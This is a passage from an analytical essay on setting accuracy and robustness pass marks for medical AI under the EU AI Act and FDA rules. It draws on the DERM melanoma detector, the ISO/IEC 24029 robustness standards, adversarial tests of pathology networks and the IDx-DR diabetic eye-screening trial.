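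*Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives the sick and the healthy equal weight as groups, so the always-no program scores only 50%, compared with 90% for the original detector and 87.5% for the more sensitive setting. But the weight of each missed melanoma depends on the make-up of the test set. This example has 499 healthy people for every person with melanoma, so one miss lowers the score as much as 499 false alarms. If the provider tested on 10,000 people of whom 200 had melanoma, a miss would count as much as 49 false alarms. The weight would fall by about a factor of ten, even though nobody had reconsidered how bad it is to miss a cancer.

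*Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) says that the relative importance of precision and sensitivity has to come from "external considerations", outside the formula. A provider could make those considerations visible by reporting each metric separately, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider more transparent. The AI Act's documentation rules require accuracy figures for specific groups of people, but don't explicitly require separate figures for each metric. Even with separate reporting, the provider still has to weight the metrics, because setting a strict pass mark for sensitivity and a loose one for precision gives sensitivity more weight. *Never mind the metrics* suggests a simpler remedy, which is for evaluators to state their assumption in a plain sentence, such as "this evaluation treats false alarms and missed detections as equally costly". A reader who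 would pass over an F1-score of 3.5% might well notice the assumption when it is written out.

### Measuring on the right people

The test included 10,000 people, but its estimate of sensitivity depends only on the 20 with melanoma. The detector identified 18 of them. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 97% for sensitivity, so the detector might miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of melanomas.

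The uncertainty is greater for a subgroup. If the test included 10 melanomas on dark skin and the detector found 9, the interval would run from about 60% to 98%. If it found 90 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 83% and 94%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the same method for its subgroup results. It also makes its significance tests stricter to account for the number of comparisons, because checking enough subgroups will turn up a few apparent gaps by chance.

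Finding 100 melanomas on dark skin is hard. NICE notes that melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, another dangerous skin cancer, are 20 to 30 times more likely in people from White ethnic groups. If 20 in 10,000 White patients have melanoma, a rate 20 times lower is one in 10,000, and a provider would have to check a million people to find 100 cases. Using hospital archives would be quicker, but they contain only melanomas that doctors eventually caught, which may be more advanced and easier to recognise than those a detector would encounter in use.

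Comparing two groups takes even more data. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, simulated a true gap of five percentage points between groups. With 8,000 patients in each group, the audit detected the gap 73% of the time. All 78 subgroups in its benchmark were smaller than that, with a median of 308 patients.

Dermatology studies have the same difficulty. Most classify skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled 18 studies with more than 70,000 test images. The AUROC was 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, a statistically significant difference. Only six of the 18 studies reported results by skin tone, so we don't know whether the gap is typical of the other 12.

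A small study can easily fail to show whether accuracy differs by skin tone. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested four apps on 34 images for each of three skin-tone groups. The apps named the right condition in 25% of attempts on the lightest skin and 18% on the darkest. Their sensitivity for cancer also varied with skin type, but chance alone would produce a variation that large about one time in six. This is weak evidence of a gap and no evidence that the apps detect cancer equally well on all skin types, though a provider could truthfully report that it had "found no significant difference".

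DERM came into use before there was much data on its accuracy for people with black or brown skin. Its maker, Skin Analytics, says that since 2020 DERM has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it assessed in people with skin types V and VI, but does not say how many there were. If there were 10, a perfect record would be compatible with a true sensitivity of 72%. DERM would have to assess about 35 cancers without missing any for the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 90%. NICE found that people with black skin made up 0% of participants in one of the main studies of DERM and 1% in another. It allowed the health service to use the tool for three years while the company gathers evidence, on condition that a health professional also reviews the case of anyone with black or brown skin. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial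 intelligence (AI) technologies* still rates the evidence on accuracy for these patients as "limited".

The provider also chooses how to define the groups it compares. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* compared several scales with a colorimeter, which measures skin colour directly, and concluded that Fitzpatrick type is not a proxy for skin tone. The Monk Skin Tone scale detected differences in an AI system's melanoma scores better. A provider who sorts patients by Fitzpatrick type could therefore miss a gap that a different scale would reveal.

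Developers usually try to keep a test set representative through *stratified sampling*, which gives it the same proportions of, say, men and women as the full dataset. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that this stops working as the list of characteristics grows. Two sexes, three age bands and two skin-tone groups make 12 combinations, so 20 melanomas aren't enough for two in each. Developers then tend to match the proportions for each characteristic separately, which can leave hardly any Black women in the test set even if the proportions of Black patients and of women match the full dataset. The developer also has to decide whether to list characteristics such as the camera used or how hard each case is to diagnose, because those left off the list are less likely to be well represented.

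### Setting the pass mark

Human performance is an obvious pass mark, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask which human to use, since a detector might beat the average dermatologist and fall short of the best. The pass mark also depends on the detector's role. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, they argue, it should outperform the dermatologist. If it only supplements visits to a family doctor, a lower level may be enough, because most of those moles would otherwise get no specialist attention. An entirely new kind of check has no human record to compare with, so the provider has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

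Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* describes targets the company set for its own detector, DERM. It requires 95% sensitivity for melanoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, which is usually less dangerous. The company based these targets on the highest clinical performance in published research, and its advisory committee of dermatologists and health economists agreed on them. Between December 2023 and November 2025, DERM found 97% of 1,889 melanomas.

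This justification is better than most because it names a source for the figure and the people who approved it, but it is incomplete because the company's table has no specificity figure. Two studies that NICE reviewed measured DERM's specificity at 73% and 45%. In the second study, dermatologists who saw patients in person reached 77%. If the company had also applied the rule of "highest clinical performance" to specificity, DERM would have failed in that study.

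With so few melanomas, the rule about chance can decide the result. If the pass mark is 90% sensitivity, the invented detector, which found 18 of 20, passes exactly. If the bottom of the confidence interval must reach 90%, it fails. Even a perfect detector would fail, because finding all 20 gives an interval that starts at about 84%. The stricter rule therefore requires a test with at least about 35 melanomas. Applying it to each skin-tone group separately would require at least that many in every group, which could keep useful detectors off the market for years. A looser rule for small groups would let the detector through, but with less assurance for patients in those groups. NICE took a middle course by adding a human check for the patients it knew least about.

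### Can a standard make these choices?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predict that Europe's harmonised standards will mostly set procedural requirements, leaving providers to make the four choices and enforcement agencies to judge the results. They say that European standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions and that scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The public description of the restarted accuracy project fits their prediction.

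They go further in their conclusion, saying that prescriptive metrics and uniform thresholds "cannot work". This is surely right for all high-risk systems together, but too strong for a single type of device. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an order on software that helps dermatologists assess suspicious skin lesions. Under the Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), makers must demonstrate at least 90% sensitivity for lesions that are likely to spread, analyse results by skin type and other risk factors, and show that doctors are more accurate with the software than without it.

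The FDA was able to set a number by narrowing the question to one kind of user and to lesions that a doctor already finds suspicious. Even so, a maker may offer a clinical reason for lower sensitivity, and specificity has no minimum, though the maker must justify the figure it reports. Many commenters on the proposal had told the agency that no single set of targets would suit every device. One wanted the lower bound of the confidence interval to exceed 90%, but the final order does not require this. So setting a number is possible, but much still depends on the maker's justification, much as the paper would suggest. The FDA, as a regulator, can also overrule objectors, whereas a standards committee needs consensus.

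Defenders of procedural standards can reply that having to document and justify a choice is a real requirement. If a provider has to write "we counted one missed melanoma as 100 false alarms, for these reasons", a dermatologist can dispute that choice and a notified body can reject it. Two providers that used weights of 20 and 500 would have to explain the difference. The AI Act already requires providers to list and justify their metrics, and a standard could also require them to state the weight their metrics imply, the number of true cases in each subgroup, and the confidence intervals. This would not set a pass mark, but it would make it harder for providers to obscure their weighting with an F-score or to rely on results from a subgroup of ten.

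The DERM case supports this reply. NICE could see the gap and require a human check because published studies recorded how few participants had black skin. But NICE also had an independent assessment group to review the evidence, a committee with clinical experts and lay members, and the power to attach conditions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that outside assessors often have limited access and resources. If nobody competent reads the justification, or the reader has no power to reject it, a provider can satisfy the requirement with a well-written defence of a poor choice. This risk is greater for hiring tools, which no notified body checks.

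## The ISO/IEC 24029 series: measuring the robustness of neural networks

A detector that finds 95% of melanomas in one clinic may find fewer in another, where the camera or the patients differ. The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes how to measure a neural network's robustness to such differences. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview of methods and sets no requirements. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full standard on using mathematical proof to assess robustness. Part 3, on testing with data, is the December 2025 draft under which providers must set their pass marks before the test. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed it as a draft in September.

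CEN-CENELEC has reissued the text of Part 1 as a European technical report, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). None of the three parts is a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so a provider who follows them gets no presumption of conformity. The committee writing prEN 18229-5, the restarted European standard on robustness, may still borrow from them.

### A definition that no system can meet

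Part 1 defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". A note explains that the wording is broad to avoid excluding hardware failures. Read literally, the definition would require an X-ray tool to do as well on a blank image, or during a power failure, as on a clear picture. Part 1 also warns against vague goals. If the goal is only for a network to cope with inputs unlike its training data, the same network could comply fully or not at all, depending on which inputs the tester picks.

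The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 repeats the definition and narrows it by introducing a *domain*, the range of inputs that the network's makers intend it to handle. Its main example is a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany. *In-domain robustness* is how well the system handles unusual conditions inside that range, such as a poor microphone or a rare word. *Out-of-domain robustness* is how well it handles inputs outside the range, such as Austrian German, which would matter to a buyer in Vienna.

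The draft also counts a change in the mix of inputs as a robustness concern. Suppose the system gets 95% of words right for men and 85% for women (invented figures). With equal numbers of each, it gets 90% right overall. This drops to 87% if 80% of the speakers are women and rises to 93% if 80% are men. A provider who tested only the mostly male mix would find no loss of performance, although the system still gets only 85% of words right for women.

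The draft lets the provider define the domain. If the X-ray provider defines it as images from fixed machines, poor results on portable ones no longer count against in-domain robustness. The provider must document the domain and state which kind of robustness it is assessing, but it doesn't have to assess both kinds. The Commission's definition of accuracy has the same weakness, since it depends on how the provider describes the task.

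### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

Part 1 groups methods for assessing robustness into three families. *Statistical methods* run the network on a dataset, calculate a metric, then repeat this under changed conditions. They can show whether the metric reaches a target, and anyone with the same data can reproduce the result. They can't rule out failures on untested inputs, and Part 1 states that testers are unlikely to cover enough variation to guarantee anything about performance.

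*Formal methods* prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including those never tested. But someone has to define the set and the property mathematically, and proofs about large networks usually need approximations.

*Empirical methods* rely on observation and expert judgement. In a field trial, for example, radiologists might use the X-ray tool for a month and report whether its behaviour was satisfactory. The trial can reveal problems that no dataset contains, but another group of radiologists might judge the same behaviour differently. Part 1 therefore recommends combining empirical methods with statistical ones. It also cautions that each method gives only a partial indicator of robustness, so the evaluator has to combine the results.

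### What a proof can cover

The property that formal methods most often try to prove is *stability*. If f is the network, x an input and ε (epsilon) a small distance, the network is stable around x when:

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

For an X-ray, robustness could mean that the tool gives the same answer for every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most one shade of grey. Testing images one by one can't confirm this, because an image with a million pixels has up to 3^1,000,000 such variants, a number with about 477,000 digits.

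Calculating with ranges can prove robustness without checking every possible input one by one. Suppose a toy classifier has two inputs, a and b, calculates the score 3a − 2b, and flags anything above zero. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.8, so it flags the case. If each input can move by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3, which proves that no change of this size can remove the flag. If each input can move by up to 0.2, the score can fall to 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.2, so a = 0.4 and b = 0.7 is a counterexample.

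Real networks have many layers, and methods that simplify the calculation make the ranges wider than necessary at each one. The final range may then extend below zero even though no actual input produces such a score. When this happens, the method gives neither a proof nor a counterexample, a result Part 2 calls inconclusive. Exact methods avoid this but can take impractically long on large networks.

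Most proofs are also *local*, meaning that they cover only one input and those close to it. In an example from Part 2, a proof might show that a network still recognises the car in one picture rotated by up to 5 degrees, but the proof would not cover other pictures. A *global* proof covers all valid inputs. It is easier to specify when each input value has a meaning of its own, as in systems that keep aircraft from colliding, than when the values are pixels in an X-ray, which have no such meaning individually.

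A proof of stability also doesn't show that a tool's answers are correct. The broken tool that never flags anything would pass every stability proof, and a working tool that misses a collapsed lung could provably keep missing it when the image changes slightly. A proof for a small ε is also little help in predicting how a tool will perform at a new hospital, where a different machine is likely to change every pixel by more than a shade or two.

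Finally, a proof applies to a mathematical description of the network, which has to match the real one. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) revises a shared language in which testers write such properties for proof software. Roy and colleagues found that the first version had no precise syntax or semantics, and that it relied on a network file format whose meaning is informal and keeps changing. Two programs could therefore in principle read the same file differently and prove different things. The new version has formal definitions, and Roy and colleagues used a theorem prover to check that these are consistent.

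### From the domain to the test

The draft of Part 3 starts with the domain, which the provider describes by setting limits on its attributes. For the X-ray tool, the limits might be adult patients, front views, fixed or portable machines, and a minimum resolution.

The provider then identifies the perturbations to test. The draft recommends starting with those expected in the domain. For portable machines, these might include blur, low contrast and tilted patients. The provider should describe the type, variability and intensity of each and justify the choice. Later, the provider adds perturbations revealed by failures during development or use. For example, a hospital might report that the tool makes errors when chest drains are present, a perturbation missing from the original list.

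The next step is to define the expected behaviour. The tool's answer should stay the same under a slight tilt, but its score might reasonably move by a few points under low contrast. The draft calls this second kind of behaviour "sensitivity", a different meaning from the share of true cases a tool finds. The draft also describes two other properties. *Relevance* is whether the right parts of the input drive the output, which a person has to judge one image at a time. *Reachability* is whether a system that acts in a sequence of steps can end up in a particular state, such as a dangerous one.

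For test data, the provider can apply changes to an ordinary test set, collect pairs of inputs that differ only in the perturbation, or compare two separate datasets. Pairs give the cleanest comparison. But taking a second X-ray of the same patient on a portable machine would expose the patient to radiation for no medical reason, so the provider will probably blur existing images by computer. The test then covers only the effects of portable machines that the provider thought to imitate. Separate datasets avoid this problem, but the draft requires that the main difference between them be the one under test, and two hospitals usually differ in their machines, their patients and the doctors who supply the diagnoses.

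Once the pass mark is fixed and justified, the provider runs the test. It must examine each perturbation separately where possible, and then "meaningful combinations" of them. Ten perturbations have 1,013 combinations of two or more, so the scope of the test depends heavily on which ones the provider considers meaningful.

After release, if the provider moves the network to hardware that handles numbers with less precision, it should check that the tool still meets its pass marks. It must also regularly collect fresh data and apply the same marks again. High-risk uses need more frequent checks, but the draft gives no interval.

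A system can also be robust because a person takes over when the input is unusual. If a tool has a fail-safe that sends unreadable images to a radiologist, the test might measure how reliably the tool recognises such images rather than how well it reads them.

### Three measures that can decide a pass

The draft describes its measures in words, but the main ones are easy to write as formulas. The *performance drop* compares a metric M, such as AUROC, under normal and changed conditions:

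drop = M(normal) − M(changed)

The system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the permitted amount. This measure suits out-of-domain tests, such as testing a system at a new hospital, where nobody can specify exactly what changed.

When testers can specify the change, they can apply it to each case and count how often the system misbehaves:

failure rate = cases that fail ÷ cases tested

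If 12 of 500 X-rays get a different answer after a 5-degree rotation, the failure rate is 2.4%. The failure rate can reveal problems that don't show up in the performance drop. Suppose the tool finds 90 of 100 collapsed lungs in the original images and 90 in blurred copies, but in the blurred copies it misses 7 that it found before and finds 7 that it missed before. Its sensitivity has not dropped, but its answer has changed in 14 of the 100 cases, so the failure rate is 14%.

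Testers can often calculate a failure rate without knowing the right answers, because they only compare the tool's outputs with each other. This makes the measure attractive for hiring tools, where testers can alter an irrelevant detail of a résumé and see whether the score changes. The disadvantage is that consistently wrong answers count as successes.

The *probability of violation* is for failures too rare to show up in an ordinary test:

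p = the chance that an input drawn at random from a defined range breaks the required property

The system counts as robust if p is below a critical level. If testers see no failures in n random trials, they can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/n, so showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million trials. One of the methods that the draft cites needs fewer trials because it splits the search into stages. Testers might find that one variation in ten brings the tool fairly close to changing its answer, that one in ten of those brings it closer still, and so on until the answer changes at the sixth stage. The probability is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and each stage may need only a few thousand trials. The result depends on how the testers draw their variations, because a tool that almost never fails under random specks of noise may fail often under the blur of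 a real portable machine.

Under the same heading, the draft includes measures of how uncertain the network seems. For example, testers can run the same image many times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and see how much the answers vary. The draft treats consistent answers as a sign of robustness, but a network can also give the same wrong answer each time.

*Adversarial inputs* need separate treatment because someone designs the changes in them to mislead the network, rather than making them at random. These changes are often too subtle for a person to notice. The draft measures robustness to them by the share of inputs that the network gets wrong when the change can't exceed a fixed size. A low figure may mean that the network is robust, or that the testers didn't search hard enough for changes that would fool it.

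### Two measures for comparing models only

The draft recommends using two further measures only to compare models, and not "in isolation as an absolute assessment". One estimates the smallest change that could alter the network's decision. The estimate depends on how steeply the score can change as the input changes:

smallest change ≥ distance from the decision threshold ÷ steepest slope

If an X-ray scores 70, the decision threshold is 50 and the score changes by at most 4 points for each unit of change in the image, then it takes at least 5 units to change the answer. But testers estimate that 4-point maximum from a sample. If they miss a spot where the score changes faster, fewer than 5 units could be enough.

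The other measure is *curvature*, which is based on the assumption that realistic inputs occupy a small, fairly smooth region among all possible inputs. The network maps this region to a region of outputs, and the simpler the shape of that output region, the more robust the network should be. The draft applies this reasoning only where the assumption holds.

The draft doesn't explain the restriction at length, but there is a good reason for it. Nobody knows how many patients a tool will misdiagnose if the smallest change that alters its output is 5 units, or if its curvature has a particular value, so there is nothing to base a pass mark on. If two networks read the same images and one scores 5 and the other 2, that is still some reason to prefer the first, though both could be too fragile to use.

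### Where the numbers stop

The draft gives no numerical pass marks for the three measures that can decide a pass. The provider has to set them based on the task, the domain, the context of use, existing knowledge and good practice.

In a hypothetical example, a chest X-ray classifier has an AUROC of 0.95 at the hospital where its provider developed it and 0.88 at a new one. With this drop of 0.07, the classifier passes if the provider had set the maximum permitted drop at 0.10 but fails if it had set it at 0.05. Two providers selling identical classifiers could therefore both follow the draft exactly and reach opposite verdicts.

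Each provider would have to justify its figure, but one could easily justify 0.10 by citing studies in which similar classifiers lost that much at new hospitals, and calling this existing knowledge. A weakness would then count as acceptable because it is common. Another provider might say that the classifier used to rank 5 in 100 pairs of patients wrongly and now ranks 12 in 100 wrongly, which makes a drop of 0.07 sound much worse.

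Chance also affects the measured drop. Suppose the new hospital supplied 200 images, 50 of them from patients with the disease. The 95% confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.88 then runs from about 0.82 to 0.94. Even if the original 0.95 is exact, the true drop could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.13, so the system could pass or fail under either mark. Part 1 calls for a statistical test at this point, but the draft's rule for performance drops only compares the measured drop with the permitted one.

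A limit on the drop can also favour the worse product. A second classifier that drops from 0.85 to 0.82 meets the stricter limit, although it is less accurate at the new hospital than the one that failed. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum performance as well as a maximum drop.

Outside bodies have set minimum levels for some narrow tasks. The World Health Organization's targets for tuberculosis screening are 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021) reports on a system whose developers used these targets to guide their choice of decision threshold before the test. The system reached 79% specificity but narrowly missed the sensitivity target, at 88%. Radiologists in India who read the X-rays for comparison averaged 75% sensitivity and 84% specificity. Even with an official target, someone still has to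 decide whether to reject a tool that falls just short of it but finds more cases than the doctors do.

### Robustness of what, and robustness to what

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that it makes little sense to call a system robust without specifying which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it has to withstand ("robustness to what"). Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. To illustrate this, they compare two superficially similar studies in which researchers measure a neural network's AUROC on medical images before and after a change.

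The kidney study is *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* by Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022). All the patients had kidney cancer and the network had to tell three types of it apart, although Tamponi and colleagues list the task as detecting kidney cancer. The researchers trained their networks on microscope slides from 897 patients in a public archive and tested them on 249 patients from Aachen, Germany. A *convolutional network*, the usual type for such images, reached an AUROC of 0.960. A *vision transformer*, a newer type that can relate distant parts of an image to each other, reached 0.958.

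They then made adversarial versions of the test images at three strengths. A doctor began to notice the changes only at about a hundred times the highest strength. The convolutional network's AUROC fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429, and the vision transformer's to 0.944, 0.908 and 0.827. On a second task, telling two types of stomach cancer apart, the convolutional network's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.000 at the highest strength. A score of zero means the changes led the network to the wrong answer every time. Random damage would have pushed the score towards 0.5, the level of guessing.

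Training on altered images helped a great deal. A convolutional network trained this way still scored 0.932 on the kidney task at the highest attack strength, and its performance on normal images dropped very little. But Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues warn that this defence requires precise knowledge of the type of attack. They recommend vision transformers instead, which were more robust without special training. That advice may be out of date, since *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* cites several methods that mislead vision transformers too.

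In the tuberculosis study, *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018) used 662 X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, about half of which showed signs of tuberculosis. They trained a convolutional network on three quarters of these images. Its AUROC was 0.985 on the training images and 0.850 on the 10% set aside for testing. On 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, the AUROC fell to 0.705.

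The table applies the two pass marks from the invented example to both studies.

| Network | Change | AUROC before | AUROC after | Drop | Below 0.05? | Below 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, convolutional | Adversarial, low | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.041 | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney, convolutional | Adversarial, medium | 0.960 | 0.749 | 0.211 | No | No |
| Kidney, convolutional | Adversarial, high | 0.960 | 0.429 | 0.531 | No | No |
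| Kidney, transformer | Adversarial, low | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.014 | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney, transformer | Adversarial, medium | 0.958 | 0.908 | 0.050 | No | Yes |
| Kidney, transformer | Adversarial, high | 0.958 | 0.827 | 0.131 | No | No |
| Tuberculosis, convolutional | New hospital and new labels | 0.850 | 0.705 | 0.145 | No | No |

The last row needs careful reading because the definition of "abnormal" changed along with the hospital. In the Shenzhen data, it meant signs of tuberculosis. In the US data, it meant any of 14 chest conditions, including hernias, and software had extracted these labels from radiologists' reports. The test therefore counted missed hernias as errors, although the network had never been trained to detect them. The network also classified 37% of the abnormal US images as tuberculosis, which Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul suggest may be overdiagnosis. The draft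 of Part 3 requires the main difference between the two datasets to be the one under test, and this comparison probably would not meet that requirement.

The starting figure of 0.850 is also uncertain, because it comes from about 66 images (a tenth of 662), which gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.94. The drop is probably real, but it could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.24. *An ensemble model approach for identifying pulmonary tuberculosis on chest X-ray* describes a combination of networks, also trained on the Shenzhen images, that did much better in a different outside test, reaching 0.880 on a dataset with tuberculosis labels. The networks differ too, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the labels.

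The tuberculosis study is flawed, but it did use data from outside its own hospital. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* cites a review by Harris and colleagues, which found that 80% of published work on such tools either used the same databases for training and testing or didn't name the test databases.

The researchers trained the kidney networks on the public archive and tested them in Aachen, so the starting scores already came from a new hospital. The networks performed well there, but the convolutional one did badly against deliberate tampering. The tuberculosis network did badly at a new hospital, and nobody reported testing it against tampering. Tamponi and colleagues match each test to its setting, treating tampering as a plausible risk for pathology slides and a change of population as the main challenge for chest X-rays. I find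 the general point more convincing than this division, because X-ray files are also open to tampering and pathology laboratories also differ from one another.

 

Tamponi and colleagues also criticise the 24029 series for covering only neural networks and treating them all alike, whatever their design or use. Shortly before the draft of Part 3 appeared, they doubted that another document could give providers the detail they need, and they proposed adding standards for particular sectors. The draft largely supports their doubt. It gives scattered examples of perturbations, such as electrical noise in heart recordings, but no list for any medical use, and it doesn't cover a hiring tool built on simpler statistical methods. It does require a written description of the domain, reasons for the choice of data and a pass mark set in advance. With those records for the tuberculosis network, a reviewer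 could have seen before the test that the hospital and the meaning of "abnormal" were about to change at the same time.

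## Diabetic eye screening: pass marks fixed before the trial

Under the ISO/IEC draft on robustness, providers are to set their pass marks before they run the test. The American makers of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, had already done this in 2017. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It often causes no symptoms at first, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. Yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

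IDx-DR moves the examination to the family doctor's office. A staff member photographs both retinas, and the software reports that it detected disease, that it did not, or that the pictures are too poor to judge. The FDA authorised IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, three months after the company applied. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

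### A trial in ten doctors' offices

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Between January and July 2017, 10 primary care sites enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. They had three attempts to get usable pictures. If those failed, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had three more.

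IDx, the company Abràmoff ran, paid for the trial. An outside firm therefore locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept IDx away from both the software and the results until the trial ended.

The software had to detect "more than mild" retinopathy, defined as level 35 or higher on the standard severity scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina. The cut-off matches a difference in care, because American eye doctors recommend a yearly check for people below it and closer attention for people above it.

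For the reference standard, a professional photographer took wide-angle, three-dimensional pictures of the same patients' retinas, along with a cross-sectional scan. Three graders at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin judged the severity by majority vote. The graders' pictures covered more than twice as much retina as the software's, which made the test harder for the software. A nearly identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test where the experts graded the same pictures that the software read.

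In the trial, the system found 173 of the 198 patients with the disease. The published sensitivity, estimated with a statistical model, is 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). The system correctly cleared 556 of the 621 patients without the disease. Partway through the trial, the researchers started recruiting people with high blood sugar to get enough cases. After correction for this, the specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

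### What "85%" meant

Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, gives the thresholds as 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. IDx-DR beat both, although the confidence interval for its sensitivity goes down to 81.8%.

The formal rule for success required the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 75% for sensitivity and above 77.5% for specificity. Under this rule, a device whose true sensitivity was only 75% would pass by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. The designers planned for a true sensitivity of 85%, and calculated that they needed 149 patients with the disease to give such a device at least an 85% chance of passing.

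As with the invented melanoma detector, the result depends on which rule applies. Using Wilson's method for the interval, a device would have to find 161 of the 198 true cases (81%) to show that its sensitivity is above 75%, and 179 (90%) to show that it is above 85%. IDx-DR found 173, which was enough for the 75% rule that the researchers had written down but not for the 85% rule that many readers probably assume.

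The two accounts of where the figures came from don't quite match. In 2018 Abràmoff and colleagues wrote that they reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements", so they depended partly on how many patients the company expected to recruit. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) say that the FDA's thresholds were 80% for both measures, and that international experts had agreed on them through a Delphi process, in which a panel works towards agreement over structured rounds. The accounts may fit together, because the figures are evenly spaced around 80%, at 75% and 85% for sensitivity (five points either side) and 77.5% and 82.5% for specificity (two and a half points either side).

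Neither paper explains why 80% was the right level. Eye specialists are one possible comparison. In three earlier studies that used the same severity scale, they found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, all below 80%.

The FDA itself considered the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should be having every year anyway. A missed case is more serious, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings give the software more chances to find it. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the software gives consistent answers. In a separate study for the FDA, staff photographed 24 patients ten times each, and 23 of them got the same answer every time. If misses were random, a patient with the disease would have about a 13% risk of being missed in the first year and less than a 2% risk of being missed two years in a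 row. Software this consistent, however, will probably miss the same patient again the next year unless the disease has got worse. The argument does hold for worsening disease, because IDx-DR detected every trial patient whose retinopathy was at level 43 or above.

### Patients who get no answer

A program that is allowed to reject pictures can improve its score by rejecting the difficult ones. The FDA therefore looked separately at *imageability*, the share of patients for whom the software gives a result. The company's test plan required novice operators to get usable pictures from at least 80% of patients. In the trial the figure was 96.1%, or 819 of the 852 patients whom the reading centre could grade.

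Of the 33 patients whom the software rejected, 10 had the disease. If these count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83% (173 of 208). But under the instructions, doctors should retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist. If every doctor does so, the 10 count as found and sensitivity is 88%, while the 23 healthy patients become unnecessary referrals and plain specificity drops from 89.5% to 86%. The right figure depends on whether the patients reach the specialist.

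The reading centre couldn't grade another 40 patients. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity was 80.7% and the lower end of the confidence interval was 76.7%, still above 75%.

Nearly half of the 73 patients missing from the main results had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the 819 patients included. Abràmoff and colleagues say that the two groups did not differ significantly by race, but their table shows that 34 of the 73 were Black (47%), compared with 231 of the 819 (28%). In a simple comparison of those two shares, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a thousand.

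### One product's evidence becomes a rule for the next

IDx-DR had no predecessor, so it went through the FDA's *De Novo* route for new kinds of device. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* notes that the decision created a new regulatory class. Later makers can use a shorter route if they show that their product is substantially equivalent to IDx-DR.

They must also meet the *special controls*, the legally binding requirements for that class. Several of these requirements follow what IDx had done. Its trial used novice photographers, and every maker must now provide a training programme and test its effect on users. IDx's repeat-photograph study became a requirement to measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. Makers must test under the expected conditions of use and report sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values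 with confidence intervals. They also need a protocol stating what size of technical change could affect safety, and a label warning that the device does not screen for other diseases. The warning matters because 6 of 11 trial patients with a possible sign of glaucoma got a negative result from IDx-DR.

The special controls for eye-screening software contain no pass mark, and makers agree their targets with the FDA one product at a time. The FDA's 2026 order on skin-lesion software, by contrast, includes a figure for sensitivity. Innolitics shows that AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in 2022 with IDx-DR as its comparison device, had stricter targets than IDx-DR. The table also includes LumineticsGo, a later system from the makers of IDx-DR that uses a cheaper handheld camera.

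| | IDx-DR | AEYE-DS | LumineticsGo |
|---|---|---|---|
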